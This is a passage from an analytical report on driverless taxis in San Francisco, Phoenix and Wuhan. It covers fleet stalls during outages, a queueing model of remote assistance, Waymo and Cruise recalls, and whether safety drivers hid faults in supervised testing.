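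The rise from 92 to almost 600 doesn't show that the cars had become more likely to stall, because the larger figure includes other kinds of incident, the fleets had grown, and more people knew that the city wanted reports. The city couldn't calculate a rate because the companies didn't provide a complete count. Cruise had answered NHTSA's questions about how often it retrieved cars and how quickly it responded, but the public version of its answers omits the figures.

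At the conference, Waymo said it had trained 2,500 first responders, including more than 900 in San Francisco's police and fire departments. The city replied that the training did not address current problems and that the remote staff needed better training. Both companies had blamed errors by remote staff for some of the sample incidents they reviewed with the city. Nicholson and colleagues pointed out that an officer directing traffic can't leave an intersection to talk to a remote adviser about one car. They listed traffic signal outages among the situations where this would matter, more than two years before a large outage occurred.

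The CPUC acknowledged in its draft decision, as quoted by SFMTA, that unplanned stops in unsafe locations "create hazards for passengers and other road users". It still allowed both companies to expand their paid driverless service on August 10. San Francisco asked the CPUC to suspend its decision on Cruise, which let the company operate citywide at all hours with no limit on fleet size.

### Ten cars in North Beach

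On the night after the vote, about ten Cruise cars stopped close together in North Beach, a crowded nightlife district, and blocked traffic for around 15 minutes. Cruise said a large music festival in Golden Gate Park, on the other side of the city, had strained the wireless network and delayed the company's connection to the cars.

Slow connections would explain why help took so long to arrive, but not why so many cars needed it at once. Either way, safety drivers could have driven the cars away without a phone network. Without them, all ten cars depended on the same wireless network and remote staff, so one disruption could hold up the whole group. Some of the clusters that SFMTA counted in 2022 may also have had a shared cause, but the reports don't show whether they did.

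### The power outage of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across the city. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for a response.

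The timeline below combines Waymo's filing to the CPUC (2026) with the city's answer, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). The start of the outage comes from Smart Cities Dive (2025), and the mayor's message comes from *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The power outage begins |
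| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests to remote assistance rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
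| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the car on Grant Avenue |
| 5:53 pm | A 911 dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about the same car |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of stopped cars to the city reach their peak |

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, Waymo's staff or others had to retrieve the car by hand. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported at least 63 retrievals in its account of a March 2026 hearing. It also said that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

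Waymo disputes that the count of 1,593 stops measures its effect on traffic. Some cars had stopped for reasons unrelated to dark signals, such as congestion or another driver's erratic behavior, and some of those retrieved by hand were parked out of the way. The CPUC's definition is supposed to count only stops in which the car can't proceed without outside help. According to Waymo, an expert would have to review each stop to be sure that the help was necessary. The objection to the total is fair, but only Waymo and the CPUC have the detailed records. The company keeps the length and location of the stops confidential, and at the hearing it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

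The city recorded only 42 incidents that afternoon and evening, or one for every 38 of Waymo's stops. It had recorded six on the previous Saturday. The city's count and Waymo's cover slightly different hours and areas, many stops harmed nobody, and city staff were too busy to write everything down. Even so, the gap suggests how incomplete San Francisco's figures for 2022 and 2023 may be, since the city compiled them in much the same way.

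Besides the ambulance and the two fire crews, stopped Waymo cars held up seven Muni vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, but the city had documented at least four. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes. That day, 911 calls from the public were about 40% above average.

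Waymo's explanation fits the early evening well but doesn't account for everything. The car near the burning substation was blocking traffic at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests. The hotline had also failed before. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called it five times on June 8, 2025, and spent 38 minutes on the line, but got an effective response only after the mayor sent a text.

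### How a queue for help grows

Waymo says its confirmation procedure dates from its early deployment and worked in smaller outages. A simple queueing model shows how it could work for a small fleet and then fail for a larger one. Suppose each of $N$ cars drives for an average of $Z$ minutes before it needs help, and an assistant spends $S$ minutes on each request. With $c$ assistants, the team can answer at most $c/S$ requests per minute. If the moving cars ask for more than that, the queue grows until enough of them are standing still to slow the flow of new requests. The average stop then lasts

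$$R = \frac{NS}{c} - Z$$

minutes, including the time the assistant spends on the request.

In an invented example, 40 assistants look after 800 cars and spend a minute on each request. On a normal day, each car requests help once every two hours, so about seven assistants are busy and no car has to wait. In a blackout, each car requests help after ten minutes of driving. The average stop then lasts ten minutes, and half the fleet is stationary at any time. With 400 cars, the assistants would just about keep up. With 1,600, the average stop would last half an hour and three quarters of the fleet would be stationary.

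The real figures are uncertain because Waymo declined at the hearing to give the ratio of remote staff to cars. Blasting News reports that the company relies on about 70 remote assistants in the United States and the Philippines. Even if all 70 had been on duty during the outage and had ignored every other city, each would have had about 12 cars to look after. The model also leaves out the traffic jam. Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, noted in its analysis of the outage that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard if they treat each car as a separate case.

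Waymo has since reduced the number of requests. It now gets an alert when requests about dark signals spike, and it can mark an area as blacked out. A Waymo manager told the hearing that cars in a regional outage then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the model, this change makes $Z$ much longer, which should help a great deal in the next blackout.

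A fix for dark traffic signals would help less after an earthquake, when the cars might also meet rubble, closed streets and a failed phone network. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require companies to prove they could handle an earthquake. The CPUC has moved some way in this direction. While considering one of Waymo's requests, its staff asked the company for more information on protecting riders during operational disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

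A different kind of shared failure occurred on July 4, 2026, when Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display near the Golden Gate Bridge and some ran out of battery power. Clark (2026) reports around a dozen stuck cars in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, while The Machine Record reports dozens in its incident registry entry, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that they blocked traffic for hours. Advice from remote staff can't move a car with a dead battery, so tow trucks had to remove some of them.

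Waymo did better during a storm that November, though a storm, unlike a substation fire, can be forecast days ahead. It reduced its fleet in advance and paused its Bay Area service around 11 am as the streets flooded. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists only two disabled or obstructing cars.

### When stopping is the hazard

Cruise told San Francisco that its unplanned stops were an appropriate and safe response. There is a good argument for this, since a car that can't determine whether the road ahead is clear should not keep moving, and Cruise's rule for pulling over after a collision led one of its cars to drag a pedestrian. SFMTA answered that a stop which avoids an imminent crash doesn't prove the car was driving safely if the car created the danger. It added that a stopped car can make other drivers brake hard, change lanes abruptly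 or swerve into a bicycle lane. Callers had described drivers using the sidewalk to get past stopped cars.

An outage in Wuhan, China, tested the argument on much faster roads. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped where they were, according to a traffic police officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). ForkLog (2026) puts the city's fleet at over 1,000, so the failure affected roughly a tenth of it. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm and sent officers out along with Apollo Go staff (Caixin Global, 2026).

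The cars stopped in traffic instead of pulling over. According to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger was trapped for nearly two hours while large trucks sped past. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes his video, in which the car's help system repeatedly disconnects him. Another passenger needed half an hour to reach customer support.

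Police said that nobody was injured, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. Stopping was plainly not the cautious option there, and the software may not have selected it. The police blamed a "system failure" without saying which system. The cars may have stopped because they had lost contact with a central service, or because their own software had failed and left them unable to pull over. China later suspended new permits for driverless vehicles, as Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports, and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews.

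Wuhan is an extreme case, and most stops on quiet streets at 25 miles an hour or less probably endanger nobody. But a stop does more harm the longer it lasts, and safety drivers had kept stops short during testing. A safety driver might take the wheel in ten seconds, while the ambulance in San Francisco was delayed for 40 minutes. A rule that stops the car at the slightest doubt can therefore make sense with a safety driver but not without one. Waymo seems to accept this, since it decided to stop asking about every doubtful signal in a blackout.

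Where the car stops also matters. A car that reaches the curb can wait for help with little disruption, so pulling over is often better than either stopping in the lane or driving on. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park after it suspended service in December. But a car waiting at a dark traffic signal for permission to cross has already stopped where it is most disruptive.

### What a test with safety drivers could have measured

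Futurism, citing city data obtained by the magazine Fast Company, reports that complaints about unplanned stops surged after Waymo phased out its safety monitors in June 2024. The city then created a separate category for driverless car incidents. But Waymo had been running some San Francisco cars without safety drivers since 2022, and it opened the service there to everyone in June 2024, so the increase may reflect many more trips as much as the missing drivers.

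The companies could have made a better comparison from their own logs. A supervised car records when it stops, what its software is uncertain about and when the driver takes over. Engineers could have counted these stops by cause and location, including those they weren't required to report. They could also have recorded how often the software would have triggered a request for remote assistance, to estimate $Z$, the time between requests, for ordinary traffic and perhaps for a few broken signals.

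The logs from supervised testing could not show how long a stranded car waits for help. With a safety driver in every car, there are as many helpers as cars ($c = N$), so no car waits for a helper who is busy with another one, and no crew has to cross the city to retrieve it. The stops also lasted far too long for what-if simulation to supply the missing data, so the average delay could be measured only in cars without safety drivers. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of Fast Company's investigation, quotes the engineering professor Missy Cummings as saying that such delays take about 20 minutes on average to resolve.

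A company could still have used its supervised data to calculate whether a given number of assistants could handle a fleet of a given size on a day with unusually many requests for help. It could also have tested this in a closed area by having dozens of cars send requests for help at once while safety drivers kept their hands off the wheel. SFMTA now wants California to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises with city agencies to test them, on the road where necessary. The state's new reports on immobilized vehicles will record what happens when such a plan fails.

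## Which other driving errors came to light in driverless service?

Most of the recalls that Waymo and Cruise filed concern cars that kept moving when they should have stopped, the opposite of the error that left cars stranded. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must describe the defect and the remedy to NHTSA. For a robotaxi the remedy is usually a software update, and because the companies own their cars, they have often installed it before they file.

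The filings are good evidence of what went wrong, but they reveal little about whether safety drivers had hidden it. Waymo did not say in any of its six filings from February 2024 to July 2026 whether supervised cars had made the same mistake. Its recalls cover only cars capable of driverless operation, so the number of vehicles in each mainly reflects the size of the driverless fleet. The number recalled rose from 444 in the first recall to 4,488 in November 2026.

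A fault can be missing from a supervised record for several reasons. Let $n$ be the miles of supervised testing, $e$ the number of times per mile that the car meets the difficult situation, and $f$ the share of those encounters that the software mishandles. As before, $q$ is the share of failures in which the safety driver takes over. The expected number of contacts or violations on record is then

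$$n \cdot e \cdot f \cdot (1-q)$$

A fault is masked if $q$ is close to 1, and rare if $e$ is so small that test cars hardly ever meet the situation. It is newly encountered if $e$ was zero because the operating domain excluded the situation, and newly introduced if $f$ was zero until a software update. A fault can fit more than one of these categories. A recall shows only that $e$ and $f$ are above zero in driverless service.

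### Vehicles in two parts

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, in San Francisco. By Cruise's account, the car had detected both sections and identified the bus as one that could bend. After the front section passed out of view, the software still predicted the bus's movement from that section, on the assumption that the rear section would follow. The rear section was slowing right in front of the car, which braked too late and hit it at about 10 miles per hour. Cruise corrected the error within two days and recalled the software on 300 cars.

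Waymo's cars made a similar mistake nine months later. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle in Phoenix on December 11, 2023. The tow truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to its right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane. Its software predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly, probably calculating that it would swing in behind the tow truck, and the car's front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

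Nobody was injured, and Waymo calls such encounters exceptionally rare. The second contact suggests that the software would have failed nearly every time it met this arrangement. In the terms above, $f$ was high and $e$ was tiny. A safety driver who saw a pickup jutting into the lane would probably have braked, but Waymo's supervised cars may never have met one at such an angle. If one had, a what-if simulation could have shown the contact that the driver's takeover prevented, since the obstacle was another road user. The fault is therefore better described as rare than as masked by safety drivers.

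Waymo began installing new software nine days after the contacts and finished on January 12, 2024. It decided to file a recall only in February, after five discussions with NHTSA. (The filing dates the decision to February 2023, an obvious misprint.) In its public account, Waymo (2024) calls the recall voluntary and attributes it to the company's own analysis and those discussions. The list of recalls therefore depends partly on which faults the regulator pursues, and Waymo may have fixed other faults without a recall.

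### A pole in an alley

On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car drove down an alley in Phoenix to collect a passenger and hit a wooden utility pole as it pulled over. It was moving at 8 miles per hour, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an online copy of Waymo's federal crash report. The car was empty and nobody was hurt.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) names four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision:

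- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface;
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score";
- the pole was in the car's intended path, as it can be when the car pulls over;
- nothing else near the pole made the car steer around it.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score. It presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, which would let a car drive over a plastic bag without swerving. Here the score was wrong, and so was the map, which could otherwise have compensated for it. The Cruise car that dragged the pedestrian also moved because of two errors, one of them in its map.

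Waymo improved the software's response to poles and added hard edges around them to the map. By June 6, all 672 affected cars had both updates. *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a blog post on road safety, suggests that the car would have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the pullover exposed the fault. It also raises the question of how low damage scores for utility poles got through peer reviews, simulation and road testing.

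Safety drivers may have contributed to that. A person in the driver's seat can easily stop a car that is creeping toward a pole, so $q$ was probably close to 1. But a takeover could have hidden only the collision. The software scores objects constantly, so if it regularly gave poles low scores, those scores would have appeared in logs from uneventful trips. The filing doesn't show whether low scores were common or whether this pole was unusual.

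### No fixed objects in 2019, at least 17 later

Waymo's 2019 data contained no contact with a fixed object, real or simulated, in 6.1 million supervised miles. From December 2022 to December 2024, Waymo's cars hit at least 17 fixed objects, including the pole. The other 16 collisions were with chains, gates and similar barriers, and Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 cars because of them, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). NHTSA had cited seven of the 16 collisions, and Waymo told the agency about the other nine.

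More driving could explain the difference without anything else having changed. Seventeen collisions in the roughly 50 million driverless miles that Teoh and colleagues studied make 0.34 per million. At that rate, a fleet would expect about two in 6.1 million miles, and the chance of none at all would be

$$e^{-0.34 \times 6.1} \approx 0.13$$

A one-in-eight chance is too high to rule out luck. If safety drivers had prevented half the collisions, the chance of recording no collisions would have been about 35%, and if they had prevented nine in ten, about 81%. The lack of collisions is therefore modest evidence that safety drivers were masking errors, but it isn't conclusive.

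The count of seventeen crashes with fixed objects is also a minimum. NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024 with 22 incidents, which included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles as well as apparent traffic violations. It had 367 reports when it closed the case, including 109 of crashes and one of an injury, according to CarComplaints' *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. If at least eight more of those crashes involved fixed objects, the chance of a clean 2019 record without any masking falls below 5%.

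New places are a weaker explanation. The utility pole stood in Phoenix, though perhaps outside the suburbs of the 2019 study. Platform Aeronaut also reproduces a report from May 2025 of a Waymo car in Chandler, which was part of Waymo's 2019 test area. The car was driving through an open parking lot gate at 9 miles per hour when its underside struck the raised gate track. Another report on the site describes the same kind of contact in Chandler a month later. Both happened after the gate recall, but its remedy was meant for barriers across the car's path, not a rail under its floor. Where the cars go within a city may have changed, though. A car that serves the public has to reach waiting riders, so it probably spends more time in alleys and parking lots than a test car did.

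New software can't be ruled out as a cause either, because the recalled cars had Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the 2019 minivans had an earlier one. But the defect was present in driverless software from March 2022 to November 2024, so it wasn't the result of one bad release. Waymo attributes the collisions to both how its system detected the barriers and how it responded to them.

Masking probably still played a part. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) quotes NHTSA as saying that several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects", and a safety driver would usually notice a chain or gate in time to brake. The 2019 replays were unlikely to show the collision that the driver had prevented, because they checked the car's path against other road users. Waymo says its internal safety processes had identified barriers as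 a weakness before the investigation began. It doesn't say whether supervised driving, driverless crashes or simulation had revealed the problem, which would be better evidence about masking than any calculation from the totals.

### School buses and a change in prediction

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behavior to two features that worked badly together.

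One feature, which Waymo had used for some time, kept the car from getting in the way of priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. The other, introduced in the August 20 software release, was a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved out of the way when it should have stayed still. The software had detected the need to yield to the bus, but it gave more weight to keeping the car from being an obstacle.

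Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and dates the first known event to September 22. On that day, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a car in Atlanta with no safety operator aboard approached a stopped bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. It is unclear from Waymo's and NHTSA's documents whether they describe the same event. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report.

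Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while looking into a rise in such events. Between November 5 and 17, the company installed new software on all 3,067 cars so that they no longer put clearing the way ahead of waiting for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions between September 25 and November 14.

Supervision before August 2025 can't have hidden this fault, because the software didn't have it yet. Supervised testing of the new release could have hidden it, since a safety driver would probably have braked when the car began to move, but the filing doesn't describe that testing. Even if no safety driver had intervened, a short test would probably have missed the fault. At NHTSA's figure of about two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet covered about 14 million miles in the seven weeks of the citations, or one citation for every 1.2 million miles. At that rate,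 a 50,000-mile road test would have had about a 4% chance of producing a citation. Much of the release's testing may also have taken place in the summer, when few school buses run.

Citations understate how often the cars made mistakes. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), a November 24 email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office, refers to 19 incidents that Austin's school district had documented. Cameras help explain why the city found so many. The bus in a later Austin case had stop-arm cameras to record passing vehicles, and violations can easily go unreported where buses have none.

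That later case happened after the remedy and had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus on January 12, 2026, then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so people at the scene were hardly reliable. A trained safety driver would still have had a much better view than the agent. Supervised driving could have exposed this error only if the car had sent remote staff the same question while the driver waited.

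In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the 2025 remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The later incidents could mean that the fix was incomplete, that remote staff made more mistakes, or that the cars had other faults around buses.

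In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asks for figures that would separate these explanations: how many times each car had met a stopped school bus, and whether each incident happened with or without onboard supervision. The number of encounters would give $e$ and, together with the incident count, an estimate of $f$. If Waymo also supplied the supervised encounters and takeovers, NHTSA could estimate $q$ for this fault, which no recall filing has made possible.

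### Left turns, floods and freeways

The table lists the remaining recalls for which a count of events is available. The last column is a judgment about the supervised record and doesn't come from the filings.

| Recall | Known events | Vehicles | Why supervised testing may not have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, left turn across oncoming traffic, 2022 | 1 crash | 80 | Possibly masked; the maneuver is common |
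| Waymo, flooded lanes on faster roads, May 2026 | 1 | 3,791 | Rare; the 2019 domain excluded heavy rain |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 13 described | 3,871 | New road type since 2019; later testing unknown |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 11 | 4,488 | Same as above |
| Waymo, police directing traffic, November 2026 | 1 crash | 4,488 | Possibly masked, and fairly rare |

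In Cruise's crash, on June 3, 2022, the company's car was turning left when it predicted that an oncoming car in the right-turn lane would turn into the same street, so it braked in the middle of the intersection. The other car, which was speeding, went straight and hit it, and people in both cars reported injuries. Cruise improved the software's predictions in July. Safety drivers could plausibly have hidden this kind of error during testing, since in Waymo's replays they had prevented nearly all the collisions between crossing or turning vehicles. But a safety driver in Cruise's car would have had to recognize that braking was wrong and complete the turn within a second or two, which is harder than stopping for a gate.

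Cruise filed another recall in August 2024, for almost 1,200 cars that could brake hard unnecessarily. Safety drivers can rarely prevent the rear-end collisions this fault causes, so records from supervised testing should include most of them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. A safety driver would very likely have stopped the car. But such floods are uncommon, and it is unclear from the filing whether a supervised car had ever encountered one. Waymo first kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent fix.

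The 2019 study did not cover freeways. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two ways cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Some hadn't recognized the construction zone, and others had prioritized avoiding a different freeway hazard.

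Like the two cars that hit the same pickup, these events came in clusters. All the cars in a fleet run the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, each car that follows can make the same mistake. The first safety driver to see a closed ramp could have turned away and warned the company before the next car arrived. Because the thirteen events fell on three days, they are much weaker evidence about the overall rate than thirteen independent events would be.

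For its June remedy, Waymo changed the software to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight and slow the car when it might be in one. It also let remote assistance do more if a car entered a zone. Freeway trips resumed on June 25, but the cars had eleven more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). None caused a collision or injury. Waymo filed its second freeway recall on November 19.

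The other recall Waymo filed that day shows how a car can lose track of an instruction that a safety driver would have remembered. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car then moved into the apparently clear intersection and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, dates the crash to May 8, 2026, and adds that the car had stopped when the officer told it to.

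It is too early to classify one other case, a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury. The agency is investigating the crash, but an investigation doesn't establish that the software was at fault.

Waymo still had no permanent fix for the freeway fault at the end of November. California's DMV had banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo had stopped freeway trips across the country. Putting safety drivers back in the cars would let Waymo gather more experience with closed lanes at lower risk, though their takeovers would again hide how some of those encounters would have ended.

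## How much could supervised data have predicted?

To forecast driverless crashes from supervised driving, an engineer has to add back the crashes that safety drivers prevented. Let $f$ now be the number of failures per million miles that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in, and $s$ the share of those failures that the safety driver averts. Let $u$ be the number of crashes per million miles that nobody in the driver's seat could avert, such as being hit from behind at a red light. The crash log from supervised testing then has a rate of

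$$f(1-s)+u$$

while the same software driving alone would crash at a rate of

$$f+u$$

The difference is $fs$, the rate of averted crashes.

The log provides only one number, which isn't enough to determine the model's three unknowns. Suppose a company logs 3.1 contact events per million supervised miles and knows that 2 of them were unavoidable, which leaves 1.1 for $f(1-s)$. If its safety drivers avert half of all failures, $f$ is 2.2 and the software alone would have 4.2 contacts per million miles. If they avert 90%, it would have 13, and if they avert 99%, 112. The crash log would be the same in all three cases, and driving more miles would only make the 3.1 more precise.

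Counting takeovers doesn't solve the problem, because only about one in a thousand takeovers in Waymo's Phoenix data prevented a contact. A company could estimate $s$ by planting faults on a closed course without warning the driver and counting how many the driver catches. But the estimate would apply only to the kinds of fault it planted.

### Why one correction factor won't do

The share of all contacts that safety drivers avert depends heavily on the type of crash. In the 2019 data from Schwall and colleagues, simulated outcomes made up 2 of the supervised cars' 15 rear-end events (13%), 14 of their 15 angled collisions (93%) and 9 of their 10 sideswipes (90%). These percentages are slightly inflated because two of the simulated outcomes replaced real, milder collisions. But they are shares of all contacts, including unavoidable ones, so $s$ could be much higher, especially for rear-end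 collisions.

Waymo counted 19 real contacts, and 46 when it added the ones safety drivers had prevented, or 2.4 times as many. Multiplying every type of crash in the log by 2.4 would give about twice as many rear-end collisions as the replays did and only a sixth as many angled ones. The factor would also be wrong in a city with a different mix of traffic. If more vehicles turned across the car's path, there would be more failures that a safety driver can catch, so the crash log would miss a larger share of the failures.

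Safety drivers prevented some collisions that were hard to avoid. In two of the simulated collisions, a vehicle pulled out of a commercial driveway after something had blocked the view between it and the Waymo car. The safety driver avoided both collisions on the road, but in one of the simulations the software had too little time to slow down much before the impact. In the only real angled collision, another vehicle ran a red light at 36 miles per hour, and the safety driver did not prevent the crash.

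The model leaves out crashes that a takeover causes. If these occur at a rate $c$, the crash rate under supervision is $f(1-s)+u+c$, and removing the driver also removes $c$. A fleet whose safety drivers overreact could then crash less often without them. Waymo's data don't suggest that this happened much in Phoenix. Schwall and colleagues graded two real contacts by their simulated outcomes, and in both the takeover had made the collision milder.

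The model also treats $s$ as fixed, although drivers pay less attention as the software improves. It counts a softened crash the same as an unsoftened one and ends each event at the first impact. It assumes that failures happen independently, which is false for a fleet whose cars all run the same software. It also omits failures without a collision, such as a car blocking an ambulance.

### Waymo's forecast and its first driverless million

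What-if simulation provided the missing quantity, $fs$. The 27 prevented contacts in 6.1 million supervised miles amount to 4.4 per million. Adding them to the 3.1 real contacts per million gives a rate of 7.5 for the software alone. The simulation doesn't separate $f$ from $u$, because some of the 19 real contacts may have been failures that the driver should have caught. Depending on how many were, $s$ could be anywhere from 59% to 100%. This uncertainty doesn't affect a forecast, which needs only the sum $f+u$.

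*Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, covers the first driverless miles that can test the forecast. It reports 20 contact events in one million miles. Nine caused no damage, and eight (40%) were related to parking. Schwall and colleagues have no parking category, so the closest match is their two reversing contacts, a type they associate with parking lots and local roads. The table makes the comparison with and without these parking and reversing contacts, using Poisson intervals.

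| Driving | Contacts | Million miles | Per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, real contacts only | 19 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 to 4.9 |
| Supervised, with prevented contacts | 46 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 5.5 to 10.1 |
| Driverless | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 |
| Supervised, with prevented contacts, without reversing | 44 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 5.2 to 9.7 |
| Driverless, without parking | 12 | 1.0 | 12 | 6.2 to 21.0 |

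With all events included, the driverless cars had 2.7 times as many contacts per mile as the what-if forecast (interval 1.5 to 4.6), so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Without the parking and reversing events, the ratio falls to 1.7 (interval 0.8 to 3.2), so the forecast could have been right. The forecast was still much closer than the crash log, from which an engineer would have expected three contacts in the first million miles.

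Leaving out the parking events after seeing the result makes the forecast look better, but there is a reason to do it. A car that carries the public has to wait at curbs and in parking lots, where other people's cars bump into it, and the Waymo car was stationary in 11 of the 20 contacts. A test car that drives around all day is less exposed to this, and its takeovers can't show how often a parked robotaxi gets scraped.

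The forecast was less accurate for the types of contact than for the total. Angled collisions, which typically happen at intersections, made up 15 of the 46 supervised events, or 2.5 per million miles. Victor and colleagues report that none of their 20 contacts was related to an intersection. At the forecast rate, the chance of no angled collision in a million miles is about 9%. Another 11 of the rear-end events from 2019 happened at traffic controls or during turns. If all of those also count as intersection collisions, the chance of no intersection collision in a million miles falls below 2%. So the forecast was probably too low for light curb contacts and too high for intersection collisions.

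That doesn't show that the simulator was wrong, because too much else had changed. The forecast applies to Chrysler minivans in a group of Phoenix suburbs, running the software of 2019. The first driverless million included some driving in California and came after years of further development. The service had changed as well. In early 2020 Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, and only 5 to 10% of them were driverless. The observed rate divided by the forecast is therefore a product of several factors:

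$$\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{forecast}} = \text{city} \times \text{vehicle} \times \text{software} \times \text{service} \times \text{error}$$

If the new software halved the contact rate, work at the curb tripled it, and the city and vehicle made no difference, the simulator's forecast was too low by a factor of 1.8. If work at the curb multiplied contacts by five, the forecast was almost exactly right. The published data don't show which assumption is closer. The later record doesn't help much either, since the IIHS counts for about 28 million driverless miles around Phoenix imply at most about six contacts per million miles, slightly below the forecast.

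Waymo could have run a cleaner test because it had supervised and driverless cars on the road at the same time. It could have put the same software in both, assigned them at random to the same streets, and recorded a forecast from the supervised data before counting the driverless cars' contacts. If Waymo ran such a test, it hasn't published the result.

### Airbags are easier to match

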